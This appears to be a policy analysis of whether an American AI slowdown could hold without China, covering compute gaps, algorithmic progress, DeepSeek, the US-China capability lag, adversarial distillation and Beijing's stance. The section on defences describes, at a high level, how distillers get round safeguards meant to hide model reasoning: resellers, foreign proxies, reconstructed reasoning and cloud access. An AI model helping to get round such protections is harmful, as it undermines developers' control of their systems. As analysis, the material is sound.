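The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing recent improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, these improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade.

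Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in changes that matter more at larger scale. One was the replacement of the LSTM by the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, the advantage grows to 352 times. A better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data adds another factor of 3.7. Including all other improvements, they calculate a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year.

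They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute, but the handicap looks small for China. Better algorithms would have given a developer training with only 10¹⁶ operations a gain of about 20 times over the period, compared with 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the gain rises smoothly between those points, a developer with a sixteenth of the larger amount would have gained about 1,200 times, or 1.9 times a year instead of 2.1. The handicap would be much greater for someone training in secret on a few dozen chips than for Alibaba or DeepSeek.

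The experiments all used fewer than 10¹⁸ operations, so the conclusions about frontier models rest on extrapolating by several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effects of data or later training, where much of the recent progress may lie.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A developer that expects to stay short of chips would look for different methods. If so, the past handicap is weak evidence of how well Chinese developers could do under a lasting shortage.

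### Can a laboratory short of chips out-invent a rich one?

Chinese developers could overtake American ones with fewer chips only if they had methods the Americans lacked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests why they might find some. A laboratory with little compute has to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while one planning an enormous training run has more to lose if an experiment fails and may prefer proven methods.

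But testing ideas also takes compute. AI companies use more of it for experiments than for final training runs, and an idea that works on a small model often fails on a large one. Rich laboratories can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch therefore expects laboratories short of compute to innovate more slowly, if anything.

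The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about talent. In its model, having 1,000 times as many excellent researchers makes progress only 25 times as fast if compute stays the same, so the project dismisses a Chinese talent advantage of 2 to 4 times as too small to matter. That seems too quick, because if speed rises as a constant power of talent, the same figures imply that 4 times the talent would make progress 1.9 times as fast. A stronger reason to discount the advantage is that China may not have it, since American companies recruit from the whole world.

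Copying an algorithm is easier than inventing one. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had published only limited information. Even with a perfect copy, the follower still needs time to train a model. Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the frontier's compute probably can't fully make up the difference with better algorithms, but it considers its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

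### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of better methods replacing chips, because its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, about four months after o1 was first shown. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. General progress in methods can't explain a tenfold saving in four months. If efficiency improved 6 times a year, that saving would take 15 months, and even at 60 times a year it would take nearly seven. Either the guess for o1 is too high, or DeepSeek had unusually good methods, or it learned from OpenAI's models.

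Reports that DeepSeek had spent only $6 million made the achievement look greater than it was. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3, the model on which it built R1, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The result covers one successful run but leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, and notes that DeepSeek had bought many of its chips just before the controls took effect.

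A company that already had the chips and the recipe might be able to repeat R1 for close to the lower number. The higher number is nearer to the cost of becoming a company that can do this kind of work than of repeating R1, and the same chips can train many models.

Some of DeepSeek's methods were new. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record a model keeps of the text so far, so the model needs less memory when it runs. Group relative policy optimisation reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning by scoring a model's several answers to the same question against one another, instead of training a second model to judge them. DeepSeek also used a much older idea, the "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with roughly a twofold saving.

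Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that DeepSeek was good at saving compute but not exceptional, since several American companies were good at it too. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft used it 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure may be high largely because of its small Phi models, which it trained mostly on synthetic data.

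DeepSeek published its methods, so rivals could use them immediately. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 model around an attention method that DeepSeek had described 14 months earlier. American companies rarely disclose their methods, but they also read published research. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese innovations also benefit American laboratories, and that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

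DeepSeek's 2026 models suggest that it still wants more chips. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 5,000 Blackwell chips for 75 days, in line with UnemploymentLabs' rough estimate, and each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is eight times Epoch's estimate for R1. DeepSeek is known for saving compute, and it apparently used its savings to get more out of a larger training run, as one would expect from the performance effect.

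### What published methods mean for a slowdown

How much these methods help China catch up depends on what the coalition limits. If it caps the compute in each training run, American developers can still use every new method. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods would raise it by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. Freezing training compute would therefore slow progress to a little over half its previous rate, although the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Progress could be slower still if new methods need ever larger training runs to produce gains, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect.

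Under such a cap, methods that both sides share help them equally, and China catches up only by adding chips. A 16-fold gap would take 4.3 years to close if Chinese training compute grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, the rate that the Institute for Progress expected for China's total compute. If it grew fivefold each year, the gap would close in 1.7 years. Chinese developers could manage the faster rate for a while by moving chips from other work into a single training run.

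Under a limit on capability, by contrast, American developers would have to stop at the threshold even if better methods would let them go further, while Chinese developers would gain from both chips and methods. With compute growing by a factor of 1.9 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, Chinese developers would close the same gap in 1.6 years. Open publication would therefore do more harm to a coalition that limits capability, as Amodei prefers, than to one that limits compute.

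Western governments could ask their laboratories to stop publishing, but the leading ones already keep their most valuable methods to themselves. OpenAI did not publish how it built o1, yet several other laboratories had reasoning models within months. A rival that sees an approach work knows where to spend its effort. Methods also spread through blog posts, conversations and researchers who change jobs. The AI Futures Project warns that security strict enough to stop this would drive many researchers away.

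A delay is easier to arrange than a ban. If Chinese developers relied entirely on American methods and got them six months late, they would need 1.7 times as much compute for the same result at *g* = 3, or 2.4 times at *g* = 6. These figures are upper bounds, because Chinese developers would hear of some methods early and invent others. Chinese laboratories might also stop publishing, which would deprive American ones of useful work.

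The case for delaying publication is strongest for methods that mainly make models more capable. Delaying safety research would defeat the purpose of slowing down, because researchers outside the leading companies could not check it or build on it. Everyone is also safer when a Chinese developer adopts a better safety method. Some research, such as a technique for training models to follow instructions, makes models both easier to control and more useful.

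Secrecy also doesn't stop the research itself, which governments would probably have to restrict to hold AI back for more than a few months. *The Closing Window* suggests that inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. This monitoring would stop working if those people moved to a country that refused inspections, or if AI systems could do the research themselves. It would also require each government to let the other see what its best researchers were doing. A coalition without China has some reason to keep its methods secret, but a deal that includes China would need much more openness about research than either side allows now.

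## How far China trails, and how much it gains by following

Methods that spread from one laboratory to another help Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rates models on a single scale. Every model to top the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with delays ranging from four to 14 months.

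The index uses item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who sat different exams. Each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. *D* is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and *s* measures how steeply scores rise around that point. A model of capability *C* should score 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))). Epoch looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known scores, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests.

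Epoch's average covers models up to December 2025, but the lag has not changed much since. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Beijing company Zhipu (Z.ai), six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Looking back and looking forward

These figures measure the time since an American model first scored what the best Chinese model scores now. Someone planning a slowdown also needs to know how long China will take to reach the current American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and estimates both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026.

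K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch's index. That put it between two earlier OpenAI models and made the backward-looking gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated score of 161, on 7 April. If past trends continue, Chinese models will match Mythos around 7 March 2027, a forward-looking gap of 11 months.

The two gaps differ when the two sides improve at different rates. If American scores rise by 18 points a year and Chinese scores by 14, a seven-point American lead is a backward-looking gap of 4.7 months and a forward-looking gap of six months. A sudden jump by the leader lengthens the forward-looking gap at once, but the backward-looking gap stays the same until the follower nears the score the leader jumped from.

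The forward-looking gap is more useful for judging a slowdown, because it is the time America could stand still before China caught up. But it is a forecast, and this one will soon be tested. In June, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is now behind schedule, and Lin cites a Reuters source who says it may be delayed until 2027.

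### Why estimates of the lag differ

K3 had almost caught up, according to the results Moonshot published for 35 tests. It beat Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released one week earlier, on 19. But 24 of the tests covered vision or agentic work (carrying out tasks with tools), and none covered advanced mathematics. K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

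Public tests also seem to understate how far Chinese models trail. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found that the lag was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, whose questions anyone can read. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. A US government study released in May found a gap similar to the one on private tests.

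In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 paper for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked at historical trends for Chinese and open-weight models together. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag than in 2025 when it measured the leading Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks.

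| Measured by | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | Capabilities Index, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| **scaling01** | Kimi K3 on the same index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| **scaling01** | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| **Ihle** | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| **Ihle** | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| **AI Security Institute** | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
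| **Fist and colleagues** | Historical trend | About 8 |

The Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, is the outlier. By November the index, with a revised method, showed a wide gap. Tom's Hardware reports 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model.

Stanford University's AI Index reported a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The figure compares their scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on a leaderboard where users choose between two answers. That percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If the leaderboard uses the usual chess formula, the 39-point difference means users prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. It doesn't measure how many months of work separate the two models.

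America's true lead is longer than its public one because American companies hold some models back. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Epoch dates models by their public release and Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. A reasonable guess is therefore that America leads by nine months in general capability and by less in coding. Opponents of a slowdown use similar figures to argue that every month counts. 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks as saying that America is "only six to nine months ahead".

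### What the lag would be without following

A developer with a sixteenth of its rivals' compute should probably be more than nine months behind. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the Institute for Progress estimates from the past relationship between compute and capabilities that the top American laboratories' 16-fold compute advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, that adversarial distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves China about 6.5 months behind, which roughly matches Epoch's finding.

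A 16-fold gap corresponds to 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is plausible because recent trends imply about 15-fold. At the 13-fold rate, recovering 6.5 months equals a fourfold increase in effective compute. If the institute is right, distillation helps Chinese laboratories as much as having four times as many chips would.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 16. The gap between the two countries, as opposed to their top laboratories, is nearer to 5.3, while Lin Junyang's estimate for the laboratories went as high as 100. Keeping the same growth rate gives:

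| American compute advantage | Lag from compute alone, in months | Months that following must explain, if the real lag is 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **5.3 times** | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| **16 times** | 13 | 6.5 |
| **100 times** | 21.6 | 15.1 |

At the national ratio, China would gain little by following. The laboratory ratio is the better measure, because chips in a provincial data centre don't train DeepSeek's models. But Beijing could move towards the national ratio by pooling chips.

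The models that American companies hold back also make it harder to estimate how much China gains by following. If the real lag is nine months and the compute gap alone would produce a lag of 13, following saves China only four months. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for these unreleased models, and also suspects that following saves China more than 6.5 months. Both can be true only if China would be more than 15 months behind without following, but ChinaTalk puts that figure at 13 or 14.

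Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Khan co-wrote the Institute for Progress report with Fist, so his estimate may not be independent of the institute's.

Distillation is only one way to follow. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. American laboratories pay high prices for the newest datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Months later, the sellers often offer them to more buyers for much less. If a follower pays a tenth of the price, it can spend the rest on something else. It also avoids paying to test ideas that the leader has already found don't work.

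### What distillation adds to a model

Developers can use a stronger model in several ways. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes four:

- The stronger model writes examples for the weaker one to learn from.
- It reveals its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning before an answer), which the weaker model learns to imitate.
- It removes errors and duplicates from training data.
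- It grades the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that developers use distilled data mostly to give a model a start, and that the big improvements come afterwards from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. CNAS answers that the start matters, because a model that begins with better skills solves more of the practice problems and so learns from harder ones. A strong grader also helps during reinforcement learning, especially on tasks like translating a whole program into another language.

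The best published numbers on how much a model gains by training on a stronger model's output come from DeepSeek. Hindustan Times reports that one of its small models went from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. But DeepSeek owned that stronger model and could see all of its reasoning. A large model learning from a rival's partly hidden output would probably gain less.

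American developers now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower that can imitate the results avoids part of that computation, so the possible savings have grown.

### The campaigns that American companies report

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting its models' outputs. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the three companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding. When Anthropic released a model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

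Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of text). On his figures, even a third of this would be a large amount of training data, 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. That is a difference of about one order of magnitude, though CNAS claims it is more than one.

Anthropic's September disclosure was much bigger. The company said five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba collected 151 million of these, targeting software engineering and long tasks. OpenAI also says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and links part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

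The volume of distillation is also weak evidence of how much it helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely impact of the February campaigns "very mixed", and describes most distillation as fairly harmless cleaning and refining of existing data. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not distillation.

A direct test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Nobody outside the companies has the data, and CNAS puts the cost of the training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science and do worse on abstract puzzles. Distilling the useful skills could produce this pattern, but so could developers working hardest on the skills customers pay for.

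CNAS infers that distillation helps Chinese companies partly from the fact that they do it. It argues that capable companies in a brutal market would be unlikely to go to so much trouble for nothing. This suggests some benefit, but a company would also distil to save money. Beren says his own company distils because paying human experts for data is slow and expensive, and he thinks China has plenty of experts who could supply such data if its laboratories needed them.

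### Theft or ordinary practice?

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing concrete. It also describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from universities into industry and that Beijing was encouraging it. Much of this distillation involves small factory models that have little to do with frontier AI.

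Distillation is common. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some American companies train their models on data from Chinese ones. The American start-up Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

American companies object to the access, which is often covert or indirect, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The Forum is an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Toner calls the February campaigns a breach of contract. Fudan University has criticised the Forum, pointing out that the Forum's members gave the group a role outside its publicly stated agenda when they began sharing information about distillation.

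Some people in China object to distillation for a different reason. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. Another report says he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, says Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

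### Defences, and what gets past them

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse, which makes failed attempts expensive. It says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says testers who try to recover hidden reasoning succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

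Even a 90 per cent cut in the 180 million messages disclosed in September would still leave 18 million, more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.8 million. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

Chinese developers could try to learn from Claude's outputs in several ways. Resellers known as transfer stations sell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on these reconstructions made other models much better. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's cloud. Amazon promises not to share their prompts with model developers, so Anthropic may not see this activity.

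Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A programmer who uses Claude sees the files it edits and the tests it runs, even if the reasoning stays hidden. A Chinese laboratory can collect these actions, keep the ones that pass the tests, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where China has gained most by following, and it is the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

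Washington could add penalties. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed H.R. 8283, a bill to identify and punish distillation campaigns, and in July Bessent threatened sanctions. The threat would matter most to Alibaba and ByteDance, which do business abroad, and less to a small lab that already can't buy American chips.

In the autumn of 2026, the defences reduced what Chinese developers could copy, but Washington restricted rented chips at almost the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president expects slower training of its Hunyuan models, and that the restrictions will most hurt small laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no other profitable business. Someone close to Moonshot told Reuters that, without overseas compute, its major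 releases could come more than a year apart, up from about six months.

If the gap widens in 2027, the timing may suggest the cause. Chan expects the loss of distilled data to affect interim updates first, because developers use that data after pre-training. He expects the loss of rented chips to affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. Tom's Hardware estimates that the two losses together would produce a gap of up to nine months.

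### Open-weight models carry the frontier further

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are now nearly the same. If the trend that Fist and colleagues describe continues, anyone will usually be able to download a model that matches a closed American model's capability about eight months after the American model reaches it. They expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, though they were less sure that its developer would publish the weights.

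Other countries get cheap models from China that Washington can't switch off. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by closing access for everyone. The next day Zhipu announced GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that costs less than a tenth as much to run as Fable. A ministry in Jakarta or a bank in São Paulo might reasonably accept a model some months behind to keep control of it.

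Developers have quickly adopted China's open models. Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, cites figures showing that Alibaba's Qwen family went from 1 per cent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, says that open publication also lets Chinese laboratories improve faster by building on one another's work. CNAS sees a less innocent version of this, in which one company distils an American model and the others then learn freely from that company.

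Despite their openness, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

A Western government that wanted to stop this could forbid its companies to use Chinese open-weight models, but it could not prevent anyone else from downloading them. A ban would take some users away from Chinese laboratories but leave them their chips and methods. It would also hurt American developers, who build on these models and can study them in detail. A slowdown, by contrast, would delay new capabilities in open models by delaying them in American ones, if Chinese developers depend on copying American models.

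### If American laboratories slowed down

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of how two kinds of American restraint would affect Chinese AI: limits on inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in AI research, and longer delays before release.

ChinaTalk concludes that restricting inputs would shrink America's lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind by less than one might expect. The Institute for Progress's numbers allow a rough check. In one of the last two columns, Chinese developers gain a fixed 6.5 months by following, and in the other they gain half of the lead that compute would give America.

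| Compute that American laboratories give up | Remaining advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if following is worth 6.5 months | Lead if following recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| **Half** | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| **Three quarters** | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

The last column is more realistic for deep cuts, because a follower can't gain 6.5 months from a leader who is hardly ahead. So ChinaTalk's conclusion still holds under this check, but only by a small margin.

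If halving American laboratories' compute shortens their lead by only about three months, it also delays the frontier by only about three months, which is awkward for supporters of a slowdown. After that, the laboratories advance as fast as before, provided their compute keeps growing at the old rate. To slow the frontier for longer, a government would have to hold down compute growth year after year, and China would close more of the gap each year.

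ChinaTalk supposes that China gains about six months by following and that American laboratories delay releasing their models by an extra six months. Chinese laboratories then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

Suppose again that Chinese developers get halfway from what they could do alone to the best American model they can use. Alone, they would be 13 months behind, so they are 6.5 months behind when American companies release every model immediately. If those companies wait six months before each release, Chinese developers are 9.5 months behind, and the true lead has grown by three months. But the newest public American model is then six months old, so people comparing public models would see a lead of only 3.5 months and might conclude that China was catching up.

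That could make the policy hard to keep. In July, Sacks was already citing K3 as proof that America must not slow down, but scaling01 thought K3 looked so strong partly because American companies were holding back their best models. A longer delay would also reduce those companies' sales without slowing frontier development, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese laboratories.

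### Why following makes a lead last longer

ChinaTalk's larger point is that China's speed partly depends on America's. Suppose half of it does. If American developers drop to half speed, Chinese developers drop to three quarters, because only the dependent half of their speed is halved. A seven-month lead then lasts 7/(0.75 − 0.5), or 28 months, instead of the 14 it would last if China stayed at full speed.

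More generally, let *k* be the share of China's speed that depends on America's. When America moves at a fraction *p* of its old speed, China moves at 1 − *k*(1 − *p*). By the time China draws level, the frontier is *L*/(1 − *k*) months behind its old schedule:

| Share of China's speed that depends on America (*k*) | Delay to the frontier from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7 months |
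| **A quarter** | 9.3 months |
| **Half** | 14 months |
| **Three quarters** | 28 months |

The Institute for Progress estimated a number of months, not a share of speed, so its estimate does not give *k* directly. But if following always recovers half of the lead that compute would produce, *k* is also one half. The relevant lead in a slowdown is then the 13 months by which China would trail on its own, and China catches up only when its unaided progress has made up all 13.

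This would barely bring a slowdown without China into the one-to-two-year range Amodei hopes for. If the national compute ratio is the right one to use, the delay falls to about eight months.

### What could break the dependence

Chinese laboratories may follow because it is cheaper than the alternatives. If American models stopped improving, the laboratories could pay Chinese experts for data, build their own practice environments and spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning. They would move more slowly at first, but *k* would fall as they adjusted. A long American slowdown would therefore probably hold them back less than their present dependence suggests. The defences against distillation already give them a reason to start adjusting.

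Recursive self-improvement in China would be more serious. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Suppose AI systems doing research increased the pace Chinese developers can manage on their own by 50%, while an American law kept American developers at half speed. China would close its 13-month gap in 13 months instead of 26, and the frontier would then be only 6.5 months behind schedule.

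China might not be the first to automate AI research, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Automation may also speed up AI progress less than people fear. Fist and colleagues note that Epoch's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, even though American companies were automating much of their research. But automated research depends on coding, the skill in which China's lag is shortest. A coalition that restricted automated research at home would need good intelligence about how far Chinese laboratories had got with it.

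A government that stole an American model's weights would eliminate the lead at once. It would have the model's full capability, could distil it without the obstacles that Anthropic puts in the way, and could use it to help build the next one. It would still need chips to run many copies. Release delays make such a theft more valuable because nobody outside the company can use its best model yet, and a slowdown would keep that model the best for longer. Fist and colleagues recommend common security guidelines for protecting weights, which would matter more during a slowdown than they do now.

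The last difficulty is that Chinese developers have less to copy as they catch up, and nothing once they draw level. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate. His company has since produced real inventions, so Chinese developers would not stop when they caught up, but they would have to pay for their own failed experiments and might well progress more slowly than they do now.

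If China took the lead, American developers could in turn learn from Chinese models, as Thinking Machines already does. They would also have far more compute than their Chinese rivals, unless they had given it up permanently. A brief Chinese lead would therefore be easier to reverse, as long as Chinese laboratories kept publishing their weights once they were ahead.

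## Whether Beijing would slow down, and how others could check

Beijing could probably also slow Chinese developers by ordering them to limit AI training, since it has restrained its technology companies before. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 they limited children to about three hours of online games a week. It is less clear whether the government wants to limit AI training, and whether foreigners could tell if it had.

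### What Beijing said about pacing

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun officially responded to the American slowdown debate on 14 September 2026. He called for open and inclusive development of AI and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, Qi reports in the Global Times. In those remarks he neither accepted nor refused a slowdown, and he did not call the proposal containment.

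Commentators in the same article made that charge. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown talk a face-saving excuse for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, blamed American zero-sum thinking, but also said no country could handle AI's challenges alone and major economies had to coordinate. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

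Amodei's plan also tightens the limits on Chinese chips, so the September reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to a slowdown offered without those limits.

In the summer of 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A government can want all of these and still want faster progress. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that in Shenzhen in November, Xi spoke of turning innovation into economic growth and of deeper cooperation on AI.

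### China's plans for global governance

China's international proposals are mostly about access to AI. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China called for risk testing and human control, and opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold other countries back. In July 2025 Beijing added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference there, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South.

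These proposals would help poorer countries obtain AI and give China a leading role in writing the rules, but none would cap training or capabilities. A pacing deal between the two strongest countries would be hard to reconcile with the proposals, because everyone else would have to wait longer for better models without having a say in the decision.

Beijing also risks little now by calling for international rules, because Trump has said he won't allow them. Its sincerity would be easier to judge if Washington offered a specific limit and China had to answer.

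### The Chinese scientists who fear loss of control

Some of China's most respected computer scientists share Amodei's fear. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, met Yoshua Bengio and other Western scientists in Beijing and signed a statement of "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is close to Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement.

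Yao went further that May in *Science*, where he, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that governments should be ready to halt the development of AI systems with worrying capabilities. His Chinese co-authors included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and the policy scholar Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University.

The concern also appears in official documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, lists the possibility of AI one day seeking power and competing with humans for control. A second version in 2025 gave more attention to loss of control. Both versions are non-binding guidance for developers.

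At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu signed a promise not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. It was the only company from mainland China among the original 16 signatories. The promise was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

A slowdown would therefore have informed supporters in China. But American scientists have given the same warnings for years without persuading Trump, and outsiders know much less about how advice reaches Xi.

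### Is China running the same race?

The Chinese government's stated priority is to put AI to use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and has little to do with building superintelligence.

China's leading AI companies have more ambitious stated goals than their government. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. So Chinese laboratories may be trying to get there first, even though their government has not officially made that a goal.

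If Beijing does put AI adoption first, a cap on the largest training runs would hurt it less than people in Washington assume. A factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts does not need a model that outperforms every engineer. Beijing would find a cap on total chips much harder to accept, because businesses need chips to run the models they already have.

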